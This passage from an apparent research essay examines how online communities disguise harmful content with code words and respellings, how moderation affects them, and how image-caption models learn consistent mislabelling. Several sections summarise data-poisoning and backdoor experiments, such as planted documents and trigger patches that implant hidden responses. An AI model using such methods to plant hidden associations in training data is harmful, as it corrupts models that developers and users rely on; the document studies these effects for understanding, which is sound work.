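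They also doubt that the humour is a disguise at all. They think it drives the trend, because people enjoy making ever more absurd variations that outsiders can't follow. That makes the intention behind any single post hard to judge. In February 2026 a local politician from Germany's far-right AfD party shared a video that asked whether "an Austrian painter" had been right about elites who drink children's blood, with a juice-box emoji that antisemites use for Jews. She later said she had recognised none of the references. If that is true, she spread a coded message without recognising it, as did the reporters who replayed the Willie Horton advertisement.

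Researchers recognise such codes partly because overt symbols appear in the same videos and partly because users reveal what the codes mean. In *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (VOX-Pol, 2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe studied comments on a Daily Mail video about Elon Musk. The video had drawn 131,000 comments, and some commenters were explaining to others how to use the dog whistles correctly.

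### How codes turn over

These cases suggest a cycle, though no single community went through all of it under observation:

1. A platform bans a term that members use openly, as Instagram did with #thinspo.
2. Members respell the term to get it past word filters.
3. The platform bans the respellings too. Members invent more of them, or borrow an ordinary word that the platform can't block without blocking everyone else who uses it.
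4. Members move part of the message into pictures, sound or screenshots, which are harder for software to interpret.
5. When moderators or journalists learn the borrowed word, members abandon it, and only its ordinary meaning remains in use.

The Instagram study, which used Twitter for comparison, gives good evidence for the first two steps. Evidence for the next two comes from the descriptions by Shaveet and colleagues and from the anti-vaccine groups. In those groups, the steps did not happen in a neat order. Koltai's interviewees were respelling words, renaming groups and posting screenshots in the same few months of 2019. The steps may be better understood as a set of techniques that members add to as enforcement tightens.

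The last step is the least certain, because none of these studies followed a borrowed word after its community had given it up. Stewart and colleagues did see individual members go back to standard spellings, but the community as a whole was moving away from them. And "dance party" had hardly lost its ordinary meaning, because millions of other people had been using the phrase for dance parties all along.

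How long a code lasts seems to depend on whether anyone acts against it. The ivory words from the 2014 list still worked in early 2017, at least two years after the list was published and about eight years after eBay's ban. Sellers also have a reason to keep their words, because buyers need to be able to search for them. In March 2023, Twitter users could still search for a term associated with pro-anorexia posts without seeing a warning, according to *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), a comparison of eating-disorder communities on three platforms.

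The respelled Instagram hashtags were still spreading when the data ended in November 2014, more than two and a half years after the ban, though the spellings kept changing. #Agartha was the most prominent hashtag in Brodersen and Fielitz's sample from autumn 2025 until collection stopped in February 2026. Nobody has measured how long a code typically lasts, and these durations are minimums because researchers usually start counting after a code has become known and stop when their data runs out.

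### Whether bans make the problem worse

Georgia Tech summarized Chancellor's study in *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) and claimed in the headline that banning makes things worse. The study offers two reasons to think so. Users replaced banned tags with many respellings, which gave people more content to find and engage with. Posts with the respellings also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts by the larger community.

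Neither finding quite establishes that moderation made posts worse. The people who respelled a hashtag may already have been the most unwell, or the most committed, before the ban, in which case the ban would have separated their posts from the rest without making anyone's worse. The researchers also couldn't count the posts that people didn't write because a tag was gone, or the people who never found the community. The Twitter comparison covers only spelling, not severity. Stewart and colleagues found that more distorted spellings got slightly more likes but not more comments.

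A later study, *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023), measured volume directly. Between November 2020 and February 2021, Facebook took down a large anti-vaccine page and then banned false claims, first about COVID-19 vaccines and later about vaccines in general. Just before this began, the researchers had identified 216 public pages and 100 public groups that discussed vaccines. They projected each trend forward from the previous year and compared the projection with actual activity up to February 2022. Engagement here means shares, comments, likes and other reactions.

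| Public venues | Posts, compared with the earlier trend | Engagement, compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower | No significant change |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% lower | 33% higher |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% lower | 22% lower |
| Pro-vaccine groups | No significant change | No significant change |

After Facebook's policies took effect, the number of anti-vaccine posts fell sharply, but total engagement with them did not fall. In the groups, each remaining post got roughly four times the engagement the trend predicted. The 33% rise was not significantly different from the change in pro-vaccine groups, so it is weak evidence that the policy backfired and better evidence that the same audience gathered around fewer posts. Broniatowski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a simulation, which matched the data best when removals shifted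 demand to the remaining venues.

A removal policy can also look successful if it is measured only in the first weeks. An earlier analysis, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Facebook's Vaccine Misinformation Content Removal Policies* (2022), found that posts on anti-vaccine pages fell to 29% of their former level and engagement fell to 23%, but both recovered over the next six months.

The remaining content on the pages became more misleading in some respects. For example, the odds that a post alleged severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 41% higher than expected from the earlier trend. But those vaccines first became available in December 2020, just as the policy began, so people suddenly had many more opportunities to make such claims. Misleading topics also increased in the groups, but they increased more in pro-vaccine groups, and Broniatowski and colleagues don't attribute that change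 to Facebook. Links to the less moderated platforms BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common in both the pages and the groups.

These figures don't properly count disguised groups. Broniatowski and colleagues selected public venues that primarily discussed vaccines in November 2020, so they would have missed a private group called "Dance Party". If members moved into such groups, posts fell by less than the table indicates. Facebook didn't eliminate these groups. Media Matters, an American media watchdog, later counted 79 active groups devoted to "sudden death" or "vaccine injury", with nearly 340,000 members in total, many of whom used code words or altered spellings.

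On TikTok, Brodersen and Fielitz found that ambiguously antisemitic posts reached further than explicit ones. Half of the explicit posts had fewer than about 1,800 views, and three quarters had fewer than about 16,500. The equivalent three-quarters figure for ambiguous posts was more than 27,000. Brodersen and Fielitz present this as an advantage of ambiguity, and they may be right, because a joke can reach people who would scroll past a slur. But TikTok may also have recognised the explicit posts more easily and removed them or limited their distribution, which would have reduced their views. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

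Moderation may also matter less than either side assumes. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* compared Twitter, where enforcement was lax, with TikTok, where it had increased, and Reddit, which in 2018 banned forums that promoted eating disorders. Despite these differences, discussions and behaviour were similar in many ways across the three.

The evidence does not fully support the claim that bans worsen the problem. Bans do change people's wording, as the Instagram study clearly shows, and they can remove a large share of open posts. It is doubtful that they reduce the audience for more than a few months, at least on Facebook, and nobody has shown that they make the average member's posts more severe. For training data, the change in wording may be the most important effect, because it turns accurately labelled posts into badly labelled ones. Chancellor suggested keeping the hashtags searchable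 and showing anyone who selects them links to organisations that offer help. This would have given people less reason to respell them and kept the captions easier to interpret.

### What a crawl collects

Moderators deal with the codes people are using now, but a training set built from years of web pages also contains all the earlier ones, and the training process usually includes no information about which came first. If a developer had trained a model on Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014, similar pictures would have appeared with #anorexia, #anarexia and #anoreksya, as if all three names were equally current.

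Borrowed words cause the opposite difficulty, because the same word then appears with unrelated kinds of content. Most posts about dance parties are about dancing, though a few Facebook groups used the phrase to mean something else in 2021. The mix of content also depends on when the developer collected the data. Shaveet and colleagues note that people less often used pictures of K-pop stars to promote eating disorders before the early 2020s, and that such videos have since proliferated. The same sort of picture could therefore have quite different associations in a dataset from 2018 and one from 2026.

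Some of the best-documented disguises may barely appear in public crawls. The "Dance Party" groups were mostly private, and a crawler can't join a group. Datasets like LAION-5B take their captions from alt text, so they include hashtags only if a person or program has copied them into that field. A platform that trains on its own users' posts, as Facebook did with Instagram, has much better access to these disguises. Nobody has reported whether the respelled eating-disorder tags were in Facebook's training data.

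Explanations of the codes are easy to crawl. The BBC's article on ivory explains some, other news reports explain what the carrot meant, and commenters teach the codes to newcomers.

Moderation also affects which posts are left to collect. LAION's team downloaded each picture some time after Common Crawl had copied its page, so if a platform deleted the picture in between, the picture and its caption would normally have been left out of the dataset. Posts whose disguise had worked were therefore more likely to remain than posts that moderators recognised.

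## Why a model learns consistent mislabelling but not random mislabelling

Even if a crawl mostly picks up posts whose disguise worked, those posts are a tiny part of a dataset with billions of pairs. The accurate captions can reasonably be expected to outweigh captions that are wrong at random, but not captions that keep giving the same wrong name to the same thing. The mathematics of training shows why, and experiments on mislabelled data mostly agree with it. These experiments apply only by analogy, since none of them used posts from a real community.

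### The argument from scale

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. They trained ALIGN, Google's counterpart to CLIP, on 1.8 billion images and their alt text with very little cleaning, and concluded that the scale of the dataset "can make up for its noise". *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still gives this explanation, provided that the dataset is large enough. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

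1. Most captions say something true about their images.
2. The wrong captions are wrong in ways that have nothing to do with what the images show.
3. As the dataset grows, the correct pairs keep reinforcing the same associations, while the errors scatter over so many subjects that none of them builds up.
4. A developer can therefore collect more data instead of cleaning it.

Jia and colleagues tested the last step. They trained models on samples of their noisy data and on Conceptual Captions, a heavily cleaned set of about three million image-caption pairs. They measured how often each model ranked a correct caption first for a test photograph.

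| Training data | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9% |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1% |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8% |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8% |

The noisy data gave better results when it had four times as many pairs. This is good evidence that scale makes up for the usual faults of alt text, at least for average performance on ordinary photographs. But a model's average performance can improve even if it learns the wrong name for one kind of carving.

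The assumption that caption errors scatter is plausible for filenames and stray numbers, which appear with pictures of everything. But false uses of "bovine bone" appear with ivory, so the error depends on the content of the picture and builds up instead of scattering.

ALIGN's filters would have removed only some of these captions. Jia and colleagues discarded any alt text shared by more than ten images, because such texts, like "1920x1080", are often irrelevant to the picture. They also discarded texts of fewer than three words, which would exclude "bovine bone". But "carved bovine bone head" and "bovine bone bracelet" are long enough to pass, and they count as separate texts under the ten-image limit. Jia and colleagues recommended further testing around sensitive religious or cultural items because of "possibly mislabeled data", so they didn't assume that scale would correct every error.

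### What a CLIP model's score measures

CLIP's training rewards a model for matching each image in a batch with its text, and each text with its image. Three years before CLIP, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals worked out the best possible score for this kind of task in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018).

Take one text *t* and a batch of images. One image came with the text, and the others are random draws from the whole dataset. Write p(*x*) for the share of all pairs whose image is *x*, and p(*x* | *t*) for the share among pairs whose text is *t*. The probability that image *i* is the true partner is then

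[p(*xᵢ* | *t*) / p(*xᵢ*)] / Σⱼ [p(*xⱼ* | *t*) / p(*xⱼ*)]

CLIP's own estimate has the same form, with exp(*s*/τ) in place of each ratio, where *s* is again the similarity score and τ the sharpness setting. The model can do no better than make the two expressions equal. Taking logarithms, and using p(*x* | *t*) = p(*x*, *t*)/p(*t*), gives

*s*(*x*, *t*)/τ = log [ p(*x*, *t*) / (p(*x*) p(*t*)) ] + constant

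The ratio is how often the image and the text occur together, divided by how often they would do so by chance. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 100 means that they occur together 100 times as often as by chance. Statisticians call the logarithm of this ratio pointwise mutual information. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2025), in *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning*, describe the same process as starting from random pairings and reweighting them to fit the data.

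*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states the result for CLIP's full loss, which also trains the model to pick the right text for each image. Training doesn't determine the constant, so the learned ratio is correct only up to a multiplicative factor, as *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out for this family of losses. A single score therefore doesn't show how strong an association is, though the difference between two scores is meaningful.

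Real models only approximate the formula. Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that CLIP's two-network design can represent any pattern of co-occurrence as closely as desired, but their proof does not consider the limits of data and training. Uesaka and colleagues note that training may miss the best solution and that the similarity function may be too restricted. Still, a model that came closer to the formula would reproduce the sellers' usage more faithfully, because the formula depends only on which images and captions occur together.

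A text-to-image model is trained to approximate p(*x* | *t*), the mix of images that accompanied a text, without dividing by how common each kind of image is overall. The two types of model can therefore learn different things from the same captions.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dataset has 100 million image-caption pairs and 10,000 of the captions are "ox bone". 9,000 of those images show bone and 1,000 show ivory. Bone and ivory each appear in 100,000 images overall, or one in a thousand, so by chance the phrase would accompany ten pictures of ivory. The actual number is 100 times that.

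If the 1,000 wrong captions were instead scattered at random over images of every kind, only about one would be on a picture of ivory.

| | Bone | Ivory, consistent errors | Ivory, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with "ox bone" | 9,000 | 1,000 | About 1 |
| Ratio to chance | 900 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Natural logarithm of the ratio | 6.8 | 4.6 | −2.3 |
| Share of the images learned for the phrase | 90% | 10% | About 0.01% |

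One caption in ten is wrong in both cases, but the association between "ox bone" and ivory is a thousand times as strong when the errors are consistent. A text-to-image model that had learned the mix perfectly would then draw ivory for one "ox bone" prompt in ten, compared with one in 10,000 if the errors were random.

A larger dataset with the same proportions wouldn't help. With ten times as many pairs, the phrase would accompany 10,000 pictures of ivory, but the ratio would still be 100. The model would only estimate that ratio more precisely.

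The rarity of the hidden content also matters, but only for CLIP. If ivory appeared in 10,000 images instead of 100,000, and 1,000 of them still had the caption "ox bone", the ratio for ivory would rise to 1,000, higher than the 900 for bone. An image search built on an ideal CLIP model would then rank ivory slightly above bone for "ox bone", even though nine out of ten "ox bone" captions were accurate. The text-to-image model would still draw ivory one time in ten.

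Honest captions elsewhere in the training data can keep the model from misnaming a picture. If half of the 100,000 images of ivory in the earlier example had the caption "elephant ivory", which appeared on nothing else, the ratio for that phrase would be 1,000. A model asked to choose between "elephant ivory" and "ox bone" for a photograph of ivory would then choose "elephant ivory". If the user offered only "ox bone" and "plastic", the model would probably choose "ox bone".

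The formula also applies to true captions that conceal a purpose. If a thousand pictures of one kind carried the same harmless phrase, the ratio would rise in the same way. Finding out which innocent words have acquired such associations in real models requires measurement.

### When context keeps two meanings apart

Most captions have more than two words, and a model processes them together. The distributional hypothesis in linguistics proposes that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) cites language models as evidence that such patterns are enough for reasonably human-like use of language. A model could therefore learn that "ox bone" tends to mean one thing beside "soup" and another beside an exact weight.

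Suppose, in the invented example, that 800 of the 1,000 ivory captions give a weight in grams, but only 200 of the 9,000 bone captions do. Ivory then appears in 80% of the images whose "ox bone" captions give a weight and in about 2% of the rest. A model that used this cue would learn the code more exactly. It would usually draw ivory for someone who wrote like a seller, but rarely for someone who asked for an ox bone carving without mentioning its weight, so users who didn't know the code would be less likely to get ivory by accident.

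This only works if the training text includes the words that reveal the disguise, and ALIGN's training data excluded alt text longer than twenty words. Good disguises also imitate ordinary context. If members of a "Dance Party" group wrote only about dancing, their words would barely distinguish their posts from real posts about dancing. A model might still pick up statistical cues that people overlook, but without any cue, it can only mix the two meanings in proportion to how often each occurs.

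Context can even support an error if the context is changed to match. In one experiment in Krestnikov (2026), *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, half of the training text consisted of Wikipedia paragraphs with names replaced by a fixed rule. For example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Given a true and a false version of a new paragraph, the models favoured the true one 46% to 49% of the time, slightly below chance. The false paragraphs agreed with one another, so nothing in them revealed the substitution.

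### Experiments with random and consistent errors

Image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, show how thoroughly random errors can cancel out. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At the highest noise level, the right label outnumbered each wrong one by only about 11 to 10, but the best network still read 91% of the test digits correctly. Noisier data required more clean examples to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 with ten random labels for each clean one and about 10,000 with fifty.

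They then made the errors less random. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they increased the share of one particular wrong label. Accuracy hardly changed until that label was about as common as the right one. This result counts against the simplest version of the worry about disguised text, because a classifier that outputs only the most likely label will usually still be right if a consistent error is less common than the correct label. A text-to-image model doesn't always draw the most likely image, so the error can still appear in some of its pictures.

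The errors in this experiment could depend on the digit but not on the individual image, whereas ivory sellers choose which objects to mislabel. The label "bovine bone" may be correct for most pictures that carry it on the web, but Cox's team judged most of the eBay sales under that name to be ivory. Errors may therefore be a small minority among all pictures labelled as bone but a majority among those of small polished carvings.

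Consistent errors also do more harm than scattered ones at the same rate. *NLPrompt* (2024) and *TecoPrompt* (2026) present methods for adapting CLIP to new categories when some labels are wrong. Both compare errors spread evenly across all categories with errors that always mislabel a given category as the same other one. *NLPrompt* describes the second kind as more damaging, and *TecoPrompt* adds that its wrong labels are often harder to distinguish. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives a theoretical guarantee for evenly spread errors and leaves errors that depend on the category or the individual example to future work.

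Experiments that corrupt captions have mostly used errors that should cancel out. *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023) describes CLIP models trained after captions were randomly swapped between image-caption pairs. *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same test on image generators, which slight corruption surprisingly improved. The researchers acknowledged that such swaps may be uncommon in practice, so they also had GPT-4 introduce errors by rewriting captions. Neither method repeatedly gives one kind of picture the same wrong name. *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024) comes a little closer, with errors confined to certain categories, but they are in category labels, not captions.

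The most direct comparison of random and consistent errors comes from Krestnikov's experiments on text. In the main ones, he trained language models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the wrong solutions his program could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

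A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time when the errors were random, and about 49% of the time when a single false rule produced them all. Models with three billion parameters showed the same pattern, at 57% and 49%. When the errors were consistent, the model preferred the more common solution. It preferred the false solution in 72% of cases when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of cases when 80% did.

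The advantage of truth over random error was thus modest, and Krestnikov found none in his smallest models. There was also an exception among the consistent errors, which he cannot explain. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct solution still got about 56%. He also withdrew an earlier claim that models resist a false rule more strongly the longer it takes to describe. The experiments show fairly well that consistency can remove the advantage of truth, but they are weaker evidence of which consistent errors do so.

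### How many wrong examples it takes

Whether false captions change what a model draws for a word depends more on their share of the examples for that word and closely related words than on their share of the whole dataset. In the invented example, the thousand false captions are 0.001% of the 100 million pairs, but 10% of the pairs with the phrase "ox bone". *Nightshade* (2023), a study of deliberate attacks on text-to-image models, found that even common subjects make up very little of a training set. Images associated with "dog" were about 0.1% of it, and those associated with "fantasy" 0.04%.

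Some experiments on language models suggest that the proportion of bad examples in the training data hardly matters, and others suggest that it does. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites both kinds. In one experiment, about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden response in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text surrounded them. In another, wrong examples failed to make a model misbehave generally when they made up less than about 5% of the human preference data used to tune it. There is no single threshold, and a rare trigger with no other use is probably easier to learn than a second meaning for a common word.

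### When honest data strengthens an error

Clarke and colleagues' own experiments suggest that correctly labelled data can do more than dilute an error. In one, a small network that could already read handwritten digits received further training on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. After this training, the network misread only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7.

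Clarke and colleagues next added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch. The share of patched digits misread as 7 rose to 60.5%, while the network almost never made this mistake on unpatched digits. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the share to 6.2%, so the amount of correctly labelled data can't explain the rise.

In the first training set, the shapes 0 to 4 and the patch always appeared together with the label "7", so the data didn't distinguish which of them the label went with. The additional images showed the shapes without the patch and with labels other than "7", which is probably why the network learned to associate "7" with the patch.

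Language models behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues trained two small models on 600 outdated bird names, each given in answer to a user called Michael. At most 10% of the models' later answers to Michael on other subjects had a 19th-century style. When the training set also included 20,000 answers that gave other users current bird names, the share rose to 72% for one model and 77% for the other, but stayed low in answers to other users.

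Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for *L*, the fraction of the unwanted behaviour that a model shows when the distinctive feature, such as the name Michael, is present:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

*n*ₚ is the number of wrong examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the wrong ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the distinctive feature, respectively. If *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 (illustrative values), training on 5,000 wrong examples alone gives *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The number of wrong examples also limits *L*, which cannot exceed 0.25 when there are only 500, no matter how much clean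 data there is.

In ivory listings, an exact weight could work like the patch. Honest captions for pictures of bone might then teach a model that "bone" alone means bone and that "bone" with a weight in grams means ivory. A developer who tested a batch of suspicious listings separately could miss an effect that they would have in the full dataset.

This remains an analogy, because Clarke and colleagues worked with constructed data, two small language models and a digit classifier, and didn't test training from scratch on web data. The effect also needs a distinctive feature. In another experiment, which used lists of numbers, removing the names from the training examples eliminated the effect in all nine versions they tried.

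### Why a community is not an attacker

Most of the evidence on how many mislabelled examples it takes to affect a model comes from deliberate poisoning, because researchers who study consistent mislabelling usually plant it themselves. An attacker chooses examples for their effect on a model, whereas ivory sellers affect one only by accident. The sellers' photographs vary, some of their captions are honest, and the words around the coded term differ between listings. Each listing would therefore probably teach a model less than an attacker's example could.

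A community can make up for this by posting more examples. Attackers usually try to use few examples to avoid detection, whereas a community may post thousands over several years. Those examples add up more when the wording is stable. Ivory sellers kept using many of the same code words, so a model would see many examples of each. The hundreds of respelled eating-disorder hashtags on Instagram would spread the examples across many spellings, unless a model learned to treat them as the same word.

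The ordinary use of a caption's words also matters. Experimenters often choose a trigger that rarely occurs elsewhere, but a phrase like "dance party" already has millions of honest uses. These could outweigh a community's meaning or, if the community's posts have some distinctive feature, help a model tell the two meanings apart. If a community's captions are true, experiments with false labels don't apply to them.

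Random noise is also a poor stand-in for a community's disguised captions. Rolnick and colleagues assumed that the errors in data collected from the world come from a random process, not from an adversary. A community that disguises its posts isn't trying to influence the model, but its errors still follow a pattern. A closer test would train two otherwise identical models, one with a real community's posts and one without them.

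## What image models have been found to associate with innocent words

No known study has tested what image models associate with phrases that a community uses as cover. Researchers have studied ordinary words, such as job titles and nationalities. They counted which words accompany which kinds of people in a public training set, and checked whether models trained on web captions make the same connections. Their results are direct evidence of what models learn from captions, but they apply to disguised captions only by analogy.

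### Gender in LAION-400M and in the models

LAION-400M contains images and their captions but no labels for the people pictured. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in nearly the whole dataset, using the 376 million image-caption pairs whose images they could still download in September 2022. A detection program drew a box around each person it found. The team discarded boxes less than 30 pixels high or wide, because automatic gender labels became unreliable at that size, and kept about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

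Three vision-language models then labelled three million sampled boxes as female, male, mixed (several people of different genders) or unclear. The team selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, with a looser rule for the rare "mixed" cases, trained a classifier on most of them, and used it to label the full set. Two people who checked 648 images never disagreed with the classifier about who was male and who was female, though it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. The race labels are less certain. The classifier agreed with the two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (average kappa 0.64, against 0.65), so much of the uncertainty comes from the categories themselves.

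With these labels, Girrbach's team could measure how strongly the dataset ties a word such as "sailor" to one gender. They took every caption that contained the word and whose image showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. For a CLIP model, they compared the word *c* with test photographs of women and of men:

*d*(*c*) = [average similarity of *c* to the women − average similarity of *c* to the men] / standard deviation of the similarities

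A positive value means the model places the word closer to women. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, the researchers used prompts like "A picture of a sailor" to collect up to 100 generated pictures that each clearly showed one man or one woman, then counted the women.

For most words, the models were biased in the same direction as the dataset. Across 2,261 social roles, a straight-line fit based on the dataset's bias explained 57% to 71% of the variation in a CLIP model's bias, depending on the test photographs, and about 64% in both versions of Stable Diffusion. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models but was weaker for a second word list with more general adjectives, which often appear in captions unrelated to people.

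This is the best available evidence that caption statistics influence a model, but it doesn't show that these particular captions caused 60 or 70% of the bias. LAION-400M's figures predicted Stable Diffusion's behaviour even though that model was trained on LAION-5B. Web datasets evidently resemble one another, so a model could match LAION-400M's statistics without being trained on it. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on unpublished image-caption pairs.

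Girrbach and colleagues suggest several sources for the variation that the line does not explain. A word may rarely appear with women but often appear beside another word that frequently does. The order of the training examples may matter, and the model may amplify what it learns. The association formula for CLIP suggests a curve instead of a straight line, but fitting curves improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points.

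The researchers could not determine how much racial bias carries over from the data to the model, because too few images captioned with the chosen words showed people who weren't white. The dataset does contain strong racial associations. Among images whose captions included any of 63 words about crime, people the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as in the dataset generally. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that CLIP retrieved mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men for the word "terrorist", and traces the same stereotype to a dataset used to train CLIP models.

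Many of the crime captions may be accurate, such as those from news reports about a war or a trial. A model can learn a harmful association from captions that are individually true, just as it could from captions that conceal a purpose.

### Ordinary searches with explicit results

The LAION-400M dataset came with a search page that used a CLIP model to find the images closest to whatever words a visitor typed. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reports searches made that September for words with no sexual meaning, including "Aunty", "Indian", "Nigerian" and "big". The searches returned many pornographic images, some of which showed sexual violence.

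The search page might partly explain the explicit results, since it ranks images by how closely CLIP matches them to the search word, whether or not their captions contain it. Birhane and colleagues therefore searched the captions directly for three words that had repeatedly brought up explicit images. They then checked each matching caption and its image's web address for any of seven terms, such as "porn", "adult" and "hot".

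| Word in the caption | Pairs | Pairs with one of the seven terms | Share of those that LAION had tagged as unlikely to be NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |

These counts make it hard to blame the search page alone, but they are rough. "Hot" and "adult" have innocent uses, and if the program also matched parts of words, it would have counted any address containing "photo". It would also have missed any pornographic picture with none of the seven terms. Birhane and colleagues take the last column as a sign that LAION's tags were unreliable, but many of the matches may really have been harmless.

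The counts also combine captions with web addresses, but the model trains only on the captions. If "porn" appears only in the address, the caption may be just a woman's name and the word "Latina", so the model trains on an explicit picture paired with innocent words. The model can use the word "porn" to distinguish explicit pictures from ordinary ones only when it is in the caption, as it could use an exact weight in the ivory listings.

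At least some captions used sexual words openly. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. Birhane and colleagues also found harmless pictures whose captions described them correctly but added sexual words. Captions like these could lead a model to associate innocent words with sexual ones even though nobody was disguising anything.

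Birhane and colleagues also showed that a similarity filter can accept a false caption and reject a true one. They gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins in her orange spacesuit. The caption "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, just below the 0.3 that LAION-400M required. A caption that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31 and would have passed. The official portrait of Barack Obama also passed with a caption that repeated the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya, but failed with an accurate one.

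"Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes" attributes the astronaut's scores to gender bias in CLIP. That may be right, but the caption that falsely calls her a housewife also correctly mentions her smile and the colour of her suit, which could have raised its score. Two captions that differed only in "astronaut" and "housewife" would have tested the explanation better. A disguised caption could benefit from accurate details in the same way. If a seller describes an ivory carving as "polished cream bovine bone carving with fine detail", only "bovine bone" is false, and the accurate words may help the listing get past a filter.

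### Sexualised pictures from harmless prompts

Other researchers have looked for similar associations in finished models rather than datasets. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (2022), Wolfe, Yang and colleagues tested nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M. They collected 20 unsexualised photographs each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives, and measured whether each photograph was closer to phrases naming the profession or to phrases about having sex with the person. The women's photographs leaned more towards the sexual phrases than the men's did. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine models for executives, in seven for doctors and in three for scientists.

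In another experiment, researchers gave image generators prompts that stated only a young person's age and gender. An NSFW classifier judged 42% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of 18-year-old girls to be sexualised, but no more than 9% of its pictures of boys at any age tested. The gap also appeared at ages under 18. Because such classifiers may be quicker to flag women, two of the researchers labelled 200 pictures from a second generator themselves. Both judged more of them sexualised than the classifier did.

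Nationality also made a large difference. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for front-facing photographs, specifying only a gender and a place. An NSFW classifier gave the pictures of Venezuelan women an average probability of 0.77 of being sexually explicit, compared with 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. The model's developers had already filtered the training images for unsafe content. Either the filter missed many unsafe images, or the model learned the association from suggestive pictures mild enough to pass.

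Newer open models still do this to some extent. Doh and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 3.5 Medium, using prompts such as "Front photo of a Black woman", some with an added adjective such as "happy". In both versions, a detector flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The team acknowledges that such detectors tend to flag women too readily, so part of the gap may come from the detector.

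In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), sixty women and non-binary social media users rated 1,200 pictures from two image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, on a six-point scale from safe to sexualised. The prompts described people's features, such as blue eyes or a hooked nose. About 22% of the ratings fell in the sexualised half of the scale. F-Lite's developers had trained it on 80 million images labelled safe for work, but its ratings did not differ significantly from Stable Diffusion's.

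It is harder to say whether plain descriptions of women produced more sexualised pictures than other descriptions did. Dinkar and colleagues report that they produced less sexualised pictures than unflattering descriptions, but the statistical package they name subtracts the first group in each comparison from the second. If they printed its output unchanged, their table shows the opposite of what they report. The overall figure of 22% is the same either way.

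These results cover open models released up to 2025. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, with neutral prompts, but it measured gender and skin tone, not sexualisation. It remains unclear whether the leading commercial generators still sexualise people in response to harmless prompts.

### Causes other than captions

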